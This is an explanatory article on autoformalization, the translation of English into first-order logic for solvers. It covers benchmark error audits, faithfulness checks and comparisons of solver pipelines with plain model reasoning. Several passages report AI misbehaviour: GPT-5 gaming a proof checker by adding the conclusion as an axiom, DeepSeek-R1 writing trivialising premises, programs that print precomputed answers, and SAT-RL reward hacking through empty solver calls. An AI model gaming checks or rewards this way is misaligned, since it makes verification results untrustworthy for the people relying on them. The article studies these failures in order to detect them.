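| Quantifier | Some smokers cough. | ∀x (Smokes(x) → Coughs(x)) | All smokers cough. |
| Scope | If everybody smokes, Bob coughs. | ∀x (Smokes(x) → Coughs(b)) | If anybody smokes, Bob coughs. |
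| Connective | Every smoker coughs. | ∀x (Smokes(x) ∧ Coughs(x)) | Everybody smokes and coughs. |
| Direction | Only smokers cough. | ∀x (Smokes(x) → Coughs(x)) | All smokers cough. |
| Negation | Alice neither smokes nor coughs. | ¬(Smokes(a) ∧ Coughs(a)) | Alice doesn't do both. |
| Inconsistent names | Bob is a smoker. | Smoker(b), while the rules use Smokes | Bob has a property that no rule mentions. |
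| Omitted common knowledge | John is Alice's father. Is he her parent? | Father(j,a) as premise, Parent(j,a) as question | Nothing connects the two predicates, so the answer is Unknown. |
| Invented premise | Alice smokes. Does Bob smoke? | Smokes(a) and Smokes(b) as premises | The conclusion has become a premise. |

Every formula in the table is grammatical, so a solver accepts them all. Experts make the same mistakes. Brunello and colleagues checked 275 entries of FOLIO, the most widely used benchmark for this task, which pairs short stories and conclusions with formulas that people wrote. They found wrong formulas in 117 entries (42.5 percent), and in 88 of these the formulas were well-formed but had the wrong meaning. They found a similar error rate, 42 percent, in 100 entries of MALLS, a dataset that GPT-4 generated. One MALLS sentence states that a vacation is relaxing if it has beautiful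 scenery and enjoyable activities. Its formula reverses the implication, so it means that every relaxing vacation has both.

The last two rows of the table are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, the rule that fathers are parents is not in the text, but most readers would want the system to add it. Brunello and colleagues stored such missing knowledge in a separate field, where a reader can see and reject it.

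### When a sentence has two right formulas

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use the sentence "Every student read a book". It has two translations:

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x,y)))

∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x,y)))

"Every student read a book" can be translated with its quantifiers in either order. As with "everyone is a friend of someone", the order decides whether each student may have read a different book or all of them read the same one. Both formulas are faithful because a speaker could intend either meaning, but a benchmark with a single reference formula counts one of them as an error.

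Brunello and colleagues judged 17.8 percent of the FOLIO entries and 51 percent of the MALLS entries ambiguous. For example, "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" may or may not rule out a pet that is both. "Some pets are not mammals" may mean one pet or at least two. An "if" in a definition may mean "if and only if". Ambiguity is partly a matter of opinion, and the two reviewers disagreed about it in 10 percent of FOLIO entries and 13 percent of MALLS entries before they discussed their verdicts.

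### How small error rates add up

A text usually has more than one premise. If a model translates each premise correctly with probability 0.97 and its errors are independent, it translates all ten premises in a set of ten correctly with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent.

| Accuracy per sentence | 5 premises all correct | 10 premises | 20 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
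| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If errors are independent, the model needs an accuracy of about 99.5 percent per sentence to get all ten premises right 95 percent of the time. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that misreads a word once tends to misread it again. At the same accuracy per sentence, clustering leaves more texts entirely correct than the table suggests.

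The same arithmetic explains much of FOLIO's high error rate. Of the 275 entries, 73 are whole stories of about six sentences each, and one incorrect sentence makes the whole entry wrong. Brunello and colleagues calculate that their count is compatible with about 82 percent of individual sentences being correct.

A wrong premise affects an answer of True only if the proof uses it. An answer of Unknown is more fragile, because an error in any premise might have blocked a proof.

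Brunello and colleagues gave three current models the vocabulary and asked them only for formulas. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three, matched FOLIO's original formulas in 50.9 percent of entries. It matched the corrected formulas in 74.2 percent of entries and in 82.7 percent of the unambiguous ones. On MALLS the three figures were 66.0, 86.0 and 93.9 percent. Much of what earlier tests counted as model error was therefore error in the answer key. These models are fairly small, and larger ones are likely to do better, but on this evidence few would reach 99.5 percent per sentence.

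### Two ways to cheat a proof checker

A model that writes both the premises and the proof can easily change the premises when it gets stuck. Kim and colleagues call this "formalization gaming" if the unfaithful formulas allow a proof that faithful ones would not. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, on 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, another benchmark of reasoning in English. The models wrote the premises, theorem and proof in Lean and could revise their code up to three times after error messages.

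When the models did everything in a single pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. Lean accepted 87 to 99 percent of the files. When the models could choose their answer, both scored 85 to 87 percent on FOLIO, and 94 percent of their definite answers (True or False) were right. In other runs, the prompt named the answer to prove, sometimes with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. When the named answer was wrong, the models mostly reported failure. A judge model rated the formulas as faithful in 95 of the 124 wrong proofs that remained across all these runs.

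Accuracy on FOLIO fell when Kim and colleagues separated the two tasks, from 85 to 70 percent for GPT-5 and from 87 to 76 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In the first stage, the model wrote the premises and the theorem with a placeholder for the proof. In the second, it had to fill in the proof without changing anything else.

GPT-5 broke the rule in the second stage, adding axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Two of those runs were on faulty problems. In the other 105, GPT-5 added the conclusion itself in 59 runs, general knowledge in 17, baseless claims in 13, and axioms that made the premises contradictory in 12. It tended to add axioms after failed attempts at an honest proof.

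DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked formulas, but they already contained its errors. In one FOLIO problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo to those Olympics, but the text doesn't give one. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not prove the theorem and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered Uncertain, since it acknowledged in its final text that the axiom was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "won the most medals at the last Olympics", which is the conclusion word for word. It had written in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. The proof was one step long, and the answer, True, matched the benchmark's label.

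A program can catch what GPT-5 did by comparing the axioms before and after the proof. No such comparison can catch DeepSeek-R1's error, because its formulas never changed and its answer was right. The judge model missed this error and another, in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the second stage had no way to send a bad translation back. A model given an unprovable theorem could only give up or cheat. A fairer design would let the model request a correction, which a person or another program would then approve.

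### Testing what a formula entails

Catching a mistranslated premise requires a reference to compare it with, which on a benchmark can be an expert's formula. The simplest method is to check with a solver whether the two formulas are equivalent, but this gives only a yes or no answer. Scoring by shared symbols is more fine-grained, but it can give a wrong translation a high score, because changing ∃ to ∀ alters one symbol and possibly the whole meaning.

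Suo and Emami (2026) proposed SIV (Structural Inference Verification), which scores a translation by what it entails. A program uses the expert's formula to derive statements that a correct translation must entail and others that it must not, and Vampire tests each one. In their example, "Every car has a black, round wheel", a correct translation must entail five statements: the full formula, and the weaker claims that every car has some wheel, a black wheel, a round wheel and a wheel in the "has" relation to it. One statement it must not entail is that everything, not just every car, has such a wheel.

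If the translation entails T of the P required statements and F of the forbidden ones, its score is

2T / (T + P + F)

A translation that omits "black" does not entail two of the five required statements, the full formula and the one about the black wheel. It entails no forbidden statements, so it scores 6 / (3 + 5 + 0) = 0.75. The forbidden statements are needed to detect translations that entail too much. For example, "Holding companies hold several companies" might become "every holding company holds every company". In Suo and Emami's example, this translation entails both required statements but also two forbidden ones, so it scores 4 / (2 + 2 + 2), or 0.67. It scored 0.94 on Smatch++, which compares formulas as graphs.

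On FOLIO formulas with deliberate errors, the severity of the error accounted for 80 percent of the variation in SIV's scores, compared with at most 17 percent for the other measures. There is less evidence from real translations. Suo and Emami audited 434 of them with an expert's help, and SIV's scores averaged 0.80 for correct translations and 0.20 for those with major errors. But only 10 of the translations with a comparable vocabulary were wrong, too few to show that SIV distinguishes correct translations from incorrect ones better than Smatch++ does. SIV also gave a perfect score to a translation that had changed "if" to "if and only if", because no forbidden statement covered that error. A new type of test now covers it.

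SIV needs a correct reference formula, so it can compare translators on a benchmark but can't check a new document. Benchmark references can also be wrong. The audit found errors in 16 of 150 FOLIO formulas.

### Comparing a formula with every reading

For new text, Clark and Katz take the comparison from grammar. Their program, FOL-Proof, uses the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand, and works in three steps:

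1. The grammar analyzes the sentence, leaving the order of the quantifiers open, and a second program lists the possible orders.
2. Fixed rules turn each resulting reading into a formula.
3. Z3 checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

The program reaches its verdict without using a language model. For "Every student read a book", it derives a formula for each of the two readings and accepts either. It rejects a formula only if it has searched all the readings it can handle and none matches. It abstains if the search is incomplete, if the grammar analysis contains something the rules don't cover, or if the solver runs out of time.

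Clark and Katz used FOL-Proof as a gate in front of a symbolic reasoner. The reasoner answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. In each cell, the first number is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the second is the accuracy on the questions that the system answered:

| Policy | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single translator, no check | 40.7% / 87.2% | 62.7% / 88.9% | 52.7% / 98.8% |
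| Certified formulas only | 25.5% / 100% | 70.2% / 100% | 56.7% / 100% |
| Certified if available, otherwise unchecked | 79.0% / 88.0% | 92.8% / 96.1% | 87.4% / 100% |

Across more than 48,000 questions, every answer that passed the gate was correct. However, 30 to 75 percent of the questions went unanswered, because a single uncertified premise blocks the whole problem. The third policy answers far more questions correctly but also gives wrong answers on two of the benchmarks. Which policy is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

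The translators were small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini), and stronger ones would surely get more formulas past the checker. They would not close the whole gap, because the checker itself causes part of it: on ProofWriter, FOL-Proof abstained on 22 percent of the formulas known to be correct. All three benchmarks consist of simple sentences generated by a program, and each needed its own settings for turning grammar into formulas. The supported English excludes most relative clauses, pronouns that refer to earlier sentences, and words such as "might", all of which are common in contracts and statutes.

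A certified formula can also be unfaithful, because the grammar allows some readings that hardly any speaker would intend. For example, it allows "Some student is not happy" to mean that no student is happy. On LongFaithCheck, a set of longer sentences that Clark and Katz built to be difficult, FOL-Proof accepted ten formulas that disagreed with the reference. Five came from sentences of this form, and the other five were ordinary scope ambiguities.

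A language model can be asked to correct a rejected formula. Clark and Katz tried this with 500 rejected translations, allowing up to three attempts each. Asking again without feedback produced a certified formula in 4.8 percent of cases. Describing the error, such as a wrong quantifier or a missing condition, raised this to 22.8 percent. Showing the model the closest formulas derived from the grammar raised it to 62.6 percent. This last figure is weak evidence that the model can correct itself, because the prompt contained the answer.

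### Syntax, round trips, votes and judges

Other checks are easier to set up and cover more kinds of text, but each has a gap.

Syntax-guided generation prevents most malformed formulas. In Putra and colleagues' NL2Logic, a language model identifies only the outermost operator of a sentence, then does the same for each part, and an ordinary program assembles the results into solver code. Over 90 percent of the formulas were valid with most of the models tested, and 99 percent with the best. But only 26 to 40 percent of the answers on FOLIO were right, while guessing among its three labels would get about a third right. With two of the larger models, another method that restricts the model's output to a formal grammar scored 53 and 61 percent. Breaking up sentences also caused new errors. For example, the system rewrote "John is unable to walk" as the negation of "John is not unable to walk"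 and got stuck in a loop.

One way to check a translation is to turn the formula back into English, formalize that English again and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) did this for 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to translate and Z3 to test equivalence. The formulas agreed for 45 to 67 percent of the rules at first, and for 79 to 86 percent after up to three rounds in which the model looked for the faulty step and repaired it. GPT-5.2 was bad at finding the faulty step and nearly always picked the first step. When Claude looked for the faulty step and GPT-5.2 did the rest, agreement rose to 91 percent on traffic law and 95 percent on wildlife law.

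Agreement between the two formulas is weaker evidence than it looks, because the check doesn't use the original sentence after the first step. Suppose a model omits the exercise condition and translates "Smokers who exercise do not cough" as ∀x (Smokes(x) → ¬Coughs(x)). The formula becomes "Smokers do not cough" in English, which translates back to the same formula. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When a separate language model compared the English versions with the originals, it found a contradiction or an unrelated meaning in about 16 percent of the rules whose formulas agreed. The rate was 1.4 to 2.5 times as high for rules whose formulas disagreed, so the test is somewhat informative, probably because difficult sentences produce unstable formulas.

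Translating a sentence several times and taking a majority vote helps if the errors differ. If three independent translations are each right 80 percent of the time, at least two are right in about 90 percent of cases. Models tend to mistranslate the same sentences, though, so the real gain is smaller. An ambiguous sentence can also split the vote when no translation is wrong. The disagreement may be more useful than the vote, because a solver can produce a structure in which one formula is true and the other false, such as one where Alice read only *Emma* and Bob read only *Dracula*. It is much easier to decide whether "Every student read a book" is true in that structure than to read two formulas. CLOVER, a system that Clark and Katz describe, leaves this decision to a language model.

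Model judges read a sentence and its formula and decide whether they match. Their accuracy depends on the model and the sentence length. On the short sentences of PrOntoQA, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 95 percent of correct formulas and rejected 98 percent of wrong ones. On LongFaithCheck, it accepted 99 percent of correct formulas but rejected only half of the wrong ones. A majority vote of three small judges did worse, rejecting 27 percent of the wrong formulas. FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 of these formulas correctly, but the same paper designed the set to use only English that FOL-Proof can handle.

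A stronger judge can save human reviewers a lot of work. Brunello and colleagues had Gemma 4 rate each formula as right, wrong or uncertain and suggest corrections. It rated about half of the entries as right, and more than 97 percent of those were correct. In a simulation, a flawless reviewer who started with the doubtful entries brought FOLIO to 90 percent accuracy after reading 20 percent of it. Reaching the same accuracy by reviewing the original dataset in random order required reading 76 percent of it.

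### Amazon's policy checker

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, already uses this approach in a commercial service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answers comply with a company's rules, for example on who may take unpaid leave. The customer supplies a policy document, and a language model turns it into formal rules. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on a similar system for finance, the service translates natural language into the input format of SMT solvers. Customers then try out the policy on sample questions and answers. Since November 2025, the service has been able to generate these itself (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025).

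AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS repeated the 99 percent figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026), which recommends the service for finance, healthcare and law. "Up to" makes this a best case, not an average. Detecting correct responses also differs from catching wrong ones, since a checker that approved everything would detect every correct response. AWS promises "provable assurance" in the launch announcement, but the proof covers only the step from rules to verdict, and the rules still depend on a translation.

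The checks are more limited than advertised. According to AWS's documentation, they support only US English and only report findings, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to block an answer. Within those limits, policy checking is a sensible use of translation, because a company translates its policy once, can have people review every rule, and then uses the same rules for thousands of answers. Only the answers have to be translated without supervision.

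### A checking procedure

1. Fix the vocabulary before translating anything. Write down the meaning of each predicate and the order of its objects, merge synonyms such as Smoker and Smokes, and use the same list for the premises and the question.
2. Mark the ambiguous sentences. Translate both readings and see whether the answer changes. If it does, ask the author of the text or report both answers.
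3. Give the model the surrounding sentences as context. Reject formulas with syntax errors, variables that no quantifier governs or predicates with the wrong number of objects.
4. Ask a solver for a structure in which all the premises are true. If there is none, they contradict each other, and the error may be in the translation or in the text.
5. For each important rule, write in English one statement that must follow from it and one that must not, formalize both and test them with a prover. This borrows SIV's idea without needing a reference formula.
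6. Have a different model translate the text again with the same vocabulary. If two formulas are not equivalent, look at a small structure in which they differ.
7. Keep common knowledge in a separate list that a person approves. Lock all the premises before the proof and compare them afterward.
8. If the answer is True or False, compare the premises used in the proof with the original sentences. If it is Unknown, look for inconsistent names and missing common knowledge before reporting it.
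9. Check a random sample of sentences by hand, and use the error rate to estimate how often a text of typical length comes out entirely correct. Report the share of questions the system declines to answer beside its accuracy on the rest.

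## When exact inference improves on neural reasoning alone

Translating a text into formulas takes extra work and introduces errors, so a solver is worth using only if the complete system does better than the same model reasoning in ordinary text. In 2023 it often did. Models have since become much better at multi-step reasoning, and whether the complete system does better now depends on the task and on how carefully the experimenters set up the comparison.

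### From RuleTaker to LINC and Logic-LM

RuleTaker is a set of computer-generated problems with facts and rules in simple English, each followed by a statement to judge true or false, where anything that can't be proved counts as false. Peter Clark, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson published it in 2020 and trained a transformer on it that used no formulas or prover. The transformer was right about 99 percent of the time on new problems, and more than 95 percent of the time on problems that needed longer chains of rules than any in its training data.

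Two years later, Honghua Zhang and colleagues showed how misleading such scores can be. They used logic problems so simple that they could set the weights of BERT, an early transformer, by hand to solve them. They then sampled problems from the same space in two ways. One method chose facts and rules at random and worked out the answers, while the other chose the answers first and then facts and rules to match. A BERT trained on one sample was nearly perfect on new problems sampled the same way but failed on the other sample. It had learned statistical cues, such as the number of rules, which helps predict the answer because more statements tend to be provable when there are more rules. A solver doesn't use such cues, so its answers don't depend on how the problems were sampled.

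LINC and Logic-LM, the translate-and-solve systems of 2023, reported large gains. On ProofWriter, a successor to RuleTaker, LINC with GPT-4 scored 26 percentage points higher than chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to write out its steps). On FOLIO, where people wrote the stories, the two scored about the same. Logic-LM reported average improvements of 39.2 percent over direct answers and 18.4 percent over chain-of-thought across five datasets.

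Those gains do not carry over to every newer model. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Logic-LM with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The combination solved 22.9 percent of the logic-grid puzzles in ZebraLogic, while Qwen3-8B without a solver solved 50.4 percent with the better of two prompts.

### What models can do without a solver

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, introduced QMFOLBench, a set of 2,880 problems that use only one-place predicates. The model must answer True, False or Unknown. The problems vary in depth (the number of rules in the main chain), in the number of extra conditions and alternatives in those rules, and in the number of distractors, which are related rules that don't affect the answer. These are the accuracies of four of the eight models tested:

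| Model | All problems | No distractors | 20 distractors | Answer is True | Answer is False | Answer is Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 97.4% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.4% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 80.0% | 85.9% | 76.6% | 98.0% | 67.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60.3% | 68.1% | 54.7% | 77.1% | 11.9% | 92.0% |

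The same GPT-5.4 scores 37 points higher when it can reason before answering. Depth makes little difference to the two best entries, which stay accurate on chains of 20 rules. Two good open models, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, lose 9 and 13 points between the simplest and the most complex problems.

Problems whose answer is False are harder for most models than those whose answer is True. A model can reach a True answer by working forward from the premises to the conclusion, but for a False answer it has to detect that the premises rule the conclusion out. In one problem, the conclusion was that some animal builds nests, has no stripes and has webbed feet. The premises implied that no stripeless animal with webbed feet builds nests, so the correct answer was False, but GPT-5.4 at high effort answered Unknown. A theorem prover avoids this weakness by trying to prove the negated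 conclusion as a separate task.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92.0 percent of the problems whose answer was Unknown, but it also answered Unknown to 87.7 percent of those whose answer was False. Only about 45 percent of its Unknown answers were correct.

QMFOLBench does not test models paired with a solver, and adding that condition would not give a fair comparison. To check the wording, Zheng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 translate each problem into English and back into formulas, and they kept the problem only if the theorem prover Vampire then returned the intended answer. The benchmark therefore leaves out problems that DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly mistranslated, so translating problems and solving them with a prover would look easier on this benchmark than on ordinary text.

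### Newer models and harder problems

First-order logic restricted to one-place predicates is among the easiest fragments, so the two best scores on QMFOLBench are weak evidence of how well models handle relations, nested quantifiers or large searches. Later models still make many errors on harder problems. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) reports scores of 93.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna on SAT-Bench, whose puzzles retell propositional formulas as stories. The two models scored 72.5 and 70.9 percent on Enigmata, a collection of 36 types of puzzle.

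A model can also reach a correct answer through wrong reasoning. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked models to write and repair machine-checkable proofs in propositional and equational logic. The best models did well on the basic tasks, but the hardest tasks were far from solved. Models often used a faulty step in a proof but rejected the same step when they saw it on its own. A proof checker would have caught the error in both cases.

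### Why puzzles and science questions part ways

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared chain-of-thought with programs for a solver, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that was not trained for long reasoning:

| Method | ZebraLogic, all | ZebraLogic, hard | EntailmentBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 28.2% | 8.9% | 81.8% |
| Prolog, no example in the prompt | 28.9% | 15.0% | 27.4% |
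| Python with a constraint solver, one example | 71.7% | 62.1% | – |

A ZebraLogic puzzle states all its rules, such as "the person in the red house owns the cat", so the difficulty is in the search. With six houses and six features, each feature has 6! = 720 possible arrangements, which gives 720⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, combinations. A solver tries a value, backtracks if it leads to a contradiction, and keeps an exact record of what it has tried. GPT-4o tended to look for direct deductions instead of trying values, which often isn't enough to solve hard puzzles.

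EntailmentBank problems need almost no search. The task is to show how a statement follows from a set of facts, and people often fill in small steps without noticing. From "cigarettes contain nicotine" and "Alice smokes cigarettes", most people conclude that Alice takes in nicotine. A solver can conclude this only if someone adds the rule that smoking something means taking in what it contains. A language model usually has such knowledge and uses it as needed, but when it writes a program for a solver, it has to work out in advance every rule the solver will need.

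Part of the contrast in the table comes from the prompts. The 71.7 percent score came from a prompt that used Python and a worked example, while the 27.4 percent score came from one that used Prolog and no example, a combination that barely helped on ZebraLogic either. A good example might have raised the EntailmentBank score, though probably not by enough to close the 54-point gap. He and Wang's arithmetic results fit the same explanation. On grade-school word problems, where the rules are implicit and the sums easy, chain-of-thought did better, by 94.6 to 87.7 percent. When the problems contained numbers of up to seven digits, the best solver method did better, by 78.0 to 69.1 percent.

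However, a solver does not always help, even when a problem requires a large search. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction* (Amonkar, Kayan et al., 2025) tested six models on four sets of constraint satisfaction problems. In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, models did worse when they wrote a program for a solver than when they solved the problem directly. The programs also became much less accurate on larger problems, although describing a larger problem takes only a few more constraints.

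### The same model with and without Prolog

The closest thing to a controlled comparison with a recent model is Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *PrologMCP*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 either reasoned in text or wrote a Prolog program, which a Prolog system then ran. The problems came from PARARULE-Plus, a synthetic dataset in the style of RuleTaker. Tokens and seconds are averages per question:

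| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 400 ordinary problems | Tokens | Seconds | 200 problems with unusual negation | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 100% | 957 | 4.6 | 95% | 1,345 | 9.5 |
| Writing Prolog | 100% | 1,426 | 5.1 | 100% | 1,548 | 6.2 |

Prolog had little room to improve results on the ordinary problems, because the model got 98.8 percent of them right even without extended reasoning.

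The other 200 problems depend on the dataset's unusual definition of "not". A rule's condition "x is not dull" holds whenever the original facts don't state that x is dull, even if other rules imply it. The prompts included this definition, but a model reasoning in text can revert to the usual one. In one problem from the ordinary set, OpenAI's o4-mini derived that Charlie was dull and therefore did not apply a rule about people who are not dull. The Prolog version looks up the original facts every time.

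This advantage of 10 problems out of 200 deserves some caution. The correct answer to all 200 is "false", so a system that always answered "false" would also score 100 percent. The Prolog prompt also included exact instructions for encoding the unusual negation, which was the hardest part of the translation. The result does show that a program applies a strange convention without lapses once somebody has written it in.

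### When the model does the solver's work

A correct answer from a solver pipeline may have come from the language model rather than the solver. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 programs by three reasoning models and the reasoning written before each one. In 85 percent of cases, the model had started solving the problem itself by trying out or eliminating values, and this took up 24 percent of all reasoning tokens.

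Most of the programs then searched for the answer again, so the effort was only redundant. But 9 percent of those that ran copied some or all of the answer from the reasoning, and 47 only printed it. When the earlier answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32 percent of the 84 that searched independently. When the earlier answer was right, both kinds of program nearly always passed, so they can't be distinguished by testing outputs alone.

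Warnings in the prompt reduced this behavior by about a quarter. A better method was to replace names, times and durations with placeholders and supply the real values only when the program ran. On two scheduling datasets, this cut the tokens used for solving by 97 percent with no loss of accuracy.

### Steadier but less accurate

If a model relies on familiar content, changing the content should lower its accuracy more than a solver's. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tested this on 81 FOLIO problems and on versions that replaced the original nouns with implausible ones but kept the same logic. The solver method was LINC, which generates ten translations of each problem into first-order logic, runs the prover Prover9 on each and takes a majority vote, ignoring translations that Prover9 can't parse.

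| Model | Chain-of-thought, original | Chain-of-thought, swapped | LINC, original | LINC, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9% | 90.1% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

LINC's accuracy never changed by a statistically significant amount, while chain-of-thought lost about 26 points with Mistral and just under 20 with Llama. But chain-of-thought was more accurate in every row, even on the swapped versions. LINC consistently got about a third of the problems wrong, which limits the usefulness of its stability.

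Asking the models to reason about each sentence before translating it helped on a larger set of 204 FOLIO problems. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 68.1 percent, close to chain-of-thought's 70.6 percent. The models are older and have at most 32 billion parameters, so the study is better evidence of what kinds of errors each method makes than of how often those errors occur today.

### Using a solver during training

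A solver can also improve a model during training. In SPRING, the method of Ali and colleagues, the model writes each reasoning step both in English and as a formula, and the solver Z3 checks the formulas. A step earns a reward if it follows from the clues but not from the earlier steps alone, which stops the model from getting rewards for restating what it has already derived. The method penalizes contradictions. After training, the model reasons without the solver.

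The right comparison is with a model trained in the same way but without rewards for its steps. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the better of two prompts in the first two rows:

| Training | ZebraLogic | AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 33.5% | 56.0% |
| Rewards without step checks | 70.9% | 67.3% | 77.1% |
| Rewards with Z3 checking the steps | 77.9% | 73.9% | 93.1% |

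Most of the improvement on the first two tests comes from the training itself. The solver adds 7 points on each of them and 16 on Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Z3 checks each step against the model's own version of the clues, so a misread clue can make a wrong step look valid, although the reward for a correct final answer discourages this.

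Sun and Meel train the model itself to use the solver. Their system, SAT-RL, rewards a correct answer, penalizes a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". It also rewards the model if Z3 finds its formula equivalent to the puzzle's underlying formula. Trained this way, Qwen3.5-9B reached 97.2 percent on SAT-Bench, ahead of the much larger Claude Sonnet 5. Qwen3.5-9B reached 83.5 percent when it could use tools but got no reward for calling a solver or writing the right formula.

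Without the reward for equivalence, some programs only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the small reward for a working solver call. Accuracy dropped from 97.2 to 91.2 percent, and the share of correct formulas from 94.0 to 80.6 percent. Even the full system gave some right answers from wrong formulas, since its accuracy was higher than its share of correct formulas. The equivalence reward needs a correct formula for every training problem, which is available for puzzles generated from formulas but not for contracts. On Enigmata, which was not part of the training, SAT-RL scored 59.9 percent, above the 47.9 percent of the version without solver rewards but below Sonnet 5.

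### Sending only the easy formal queries to a solver

Many queries don't need a language model. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, built a router for a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. It classifies each query by the kinds of words and symbols in it, then sends arithmetic, algebra and logic queries to exact programs, and word problems to a small language model. The logic program, which works like Datalog, answered all 25 RuleTaker questions correctly, typically in about 2 milliseconds. When calling the same programs was left to the language model, it answered 59 percent of these questions correctly. Its errors often occurred because it never called the logic program.

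Over all 100 test questions, the router scored 78.0 percent and the tool-calling model 58.7 percent, with the router using less than half the energy. Sadhu and colleagues also report 98.3 percent for the router, but that version allows 512 tokens for each word problem instead of 30. The four types of question were easy to tell apart, and a simpler classifier also sorted all 100 correctly. A small parser can read RuleTaker's English because it comes from templates. Ordinary text, such as a lawyer's email, would need to be translated into logic, which could introduce errors.

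### The arguments on each side

A model that is right 97.4 percent of the time makes 26 errors in 1,000 answers, and defenders of solvers can point out that nothing in the answers shows which ones are wrong. With a solver, correctness depends on whether the formulas are right, which people can review. A gate like FOL-Proof lets only certified translations through, so the system gives fewer answers but makes very few errors. This argument doesn't depend on models being bad at logic, so it will still hold as they improve.

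Sceptics can reply that translating a problem into logic is now more error-prone than the model's own reasoning. Suppose a problem has 40 premises and a model answers 98.8 percent of such problems correctly without a solver, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on the problems with 20 distractors. If the solver needs every premise to be correct and errors are independent, a translator would have to get 99.97 percent of sentences right to do equally well. The real requirement is lower, because some errors don't affect the answer, but it is still demanding. A model that reasons in text can also tolerate a vague sentence and supply a missing fact. A strong model with a code interpreter can call a solver when a problem seems to need a large search, whereas a fixed pipeline may force it to translate problems it would do better to solve directly.

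Sceptics are right that solvers add little to the best models' average accuracy on short, clearly worded deductions. But solvers are still useful, as their defenders argue, when the rules are explicit and the search is large, or when an error is much worse than a refusal. Smaller models still gain from solvers on formal queries, provided something other than the model reliably recognizes those queries.

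### Designing a fair comparison

Few published comparisons show whether exact inference would help in a particular application, so a prospective user usually has to run one. The solver arm and the text-only arm should use the same model. Mensfelt and colleagues' second comparison sets GPT-4.1 with Prolog against o4-mini without it, so the effect of Prolog can't be separated from the difference between the models. Both arms should also have the same budget, including hidden reasoning, retries and repeated samples. If the solver arm takes a vote over ten translations, the text-only arm should get a vote over ten answers, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' study. The prompts should be equally good and have the same number of worked examples.

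Both arms should have the same tools, including a code interpreter and the solver. In one arm the model must translate every problem, while in the other it can choose whether to translate. This compares the pipeline with what a user of a current model would otherwise have. A third arm without tools shows how much of the benefit comes from tools in general.

The experimenters then have to make sure that the solver, not the model, finds the answer. They can use placeholders, as Amonkar and colleagues did, or change the data after the model has written its program and run the program again. A program that only prints a stored answer will repeat the old one instead of searching for the new one.

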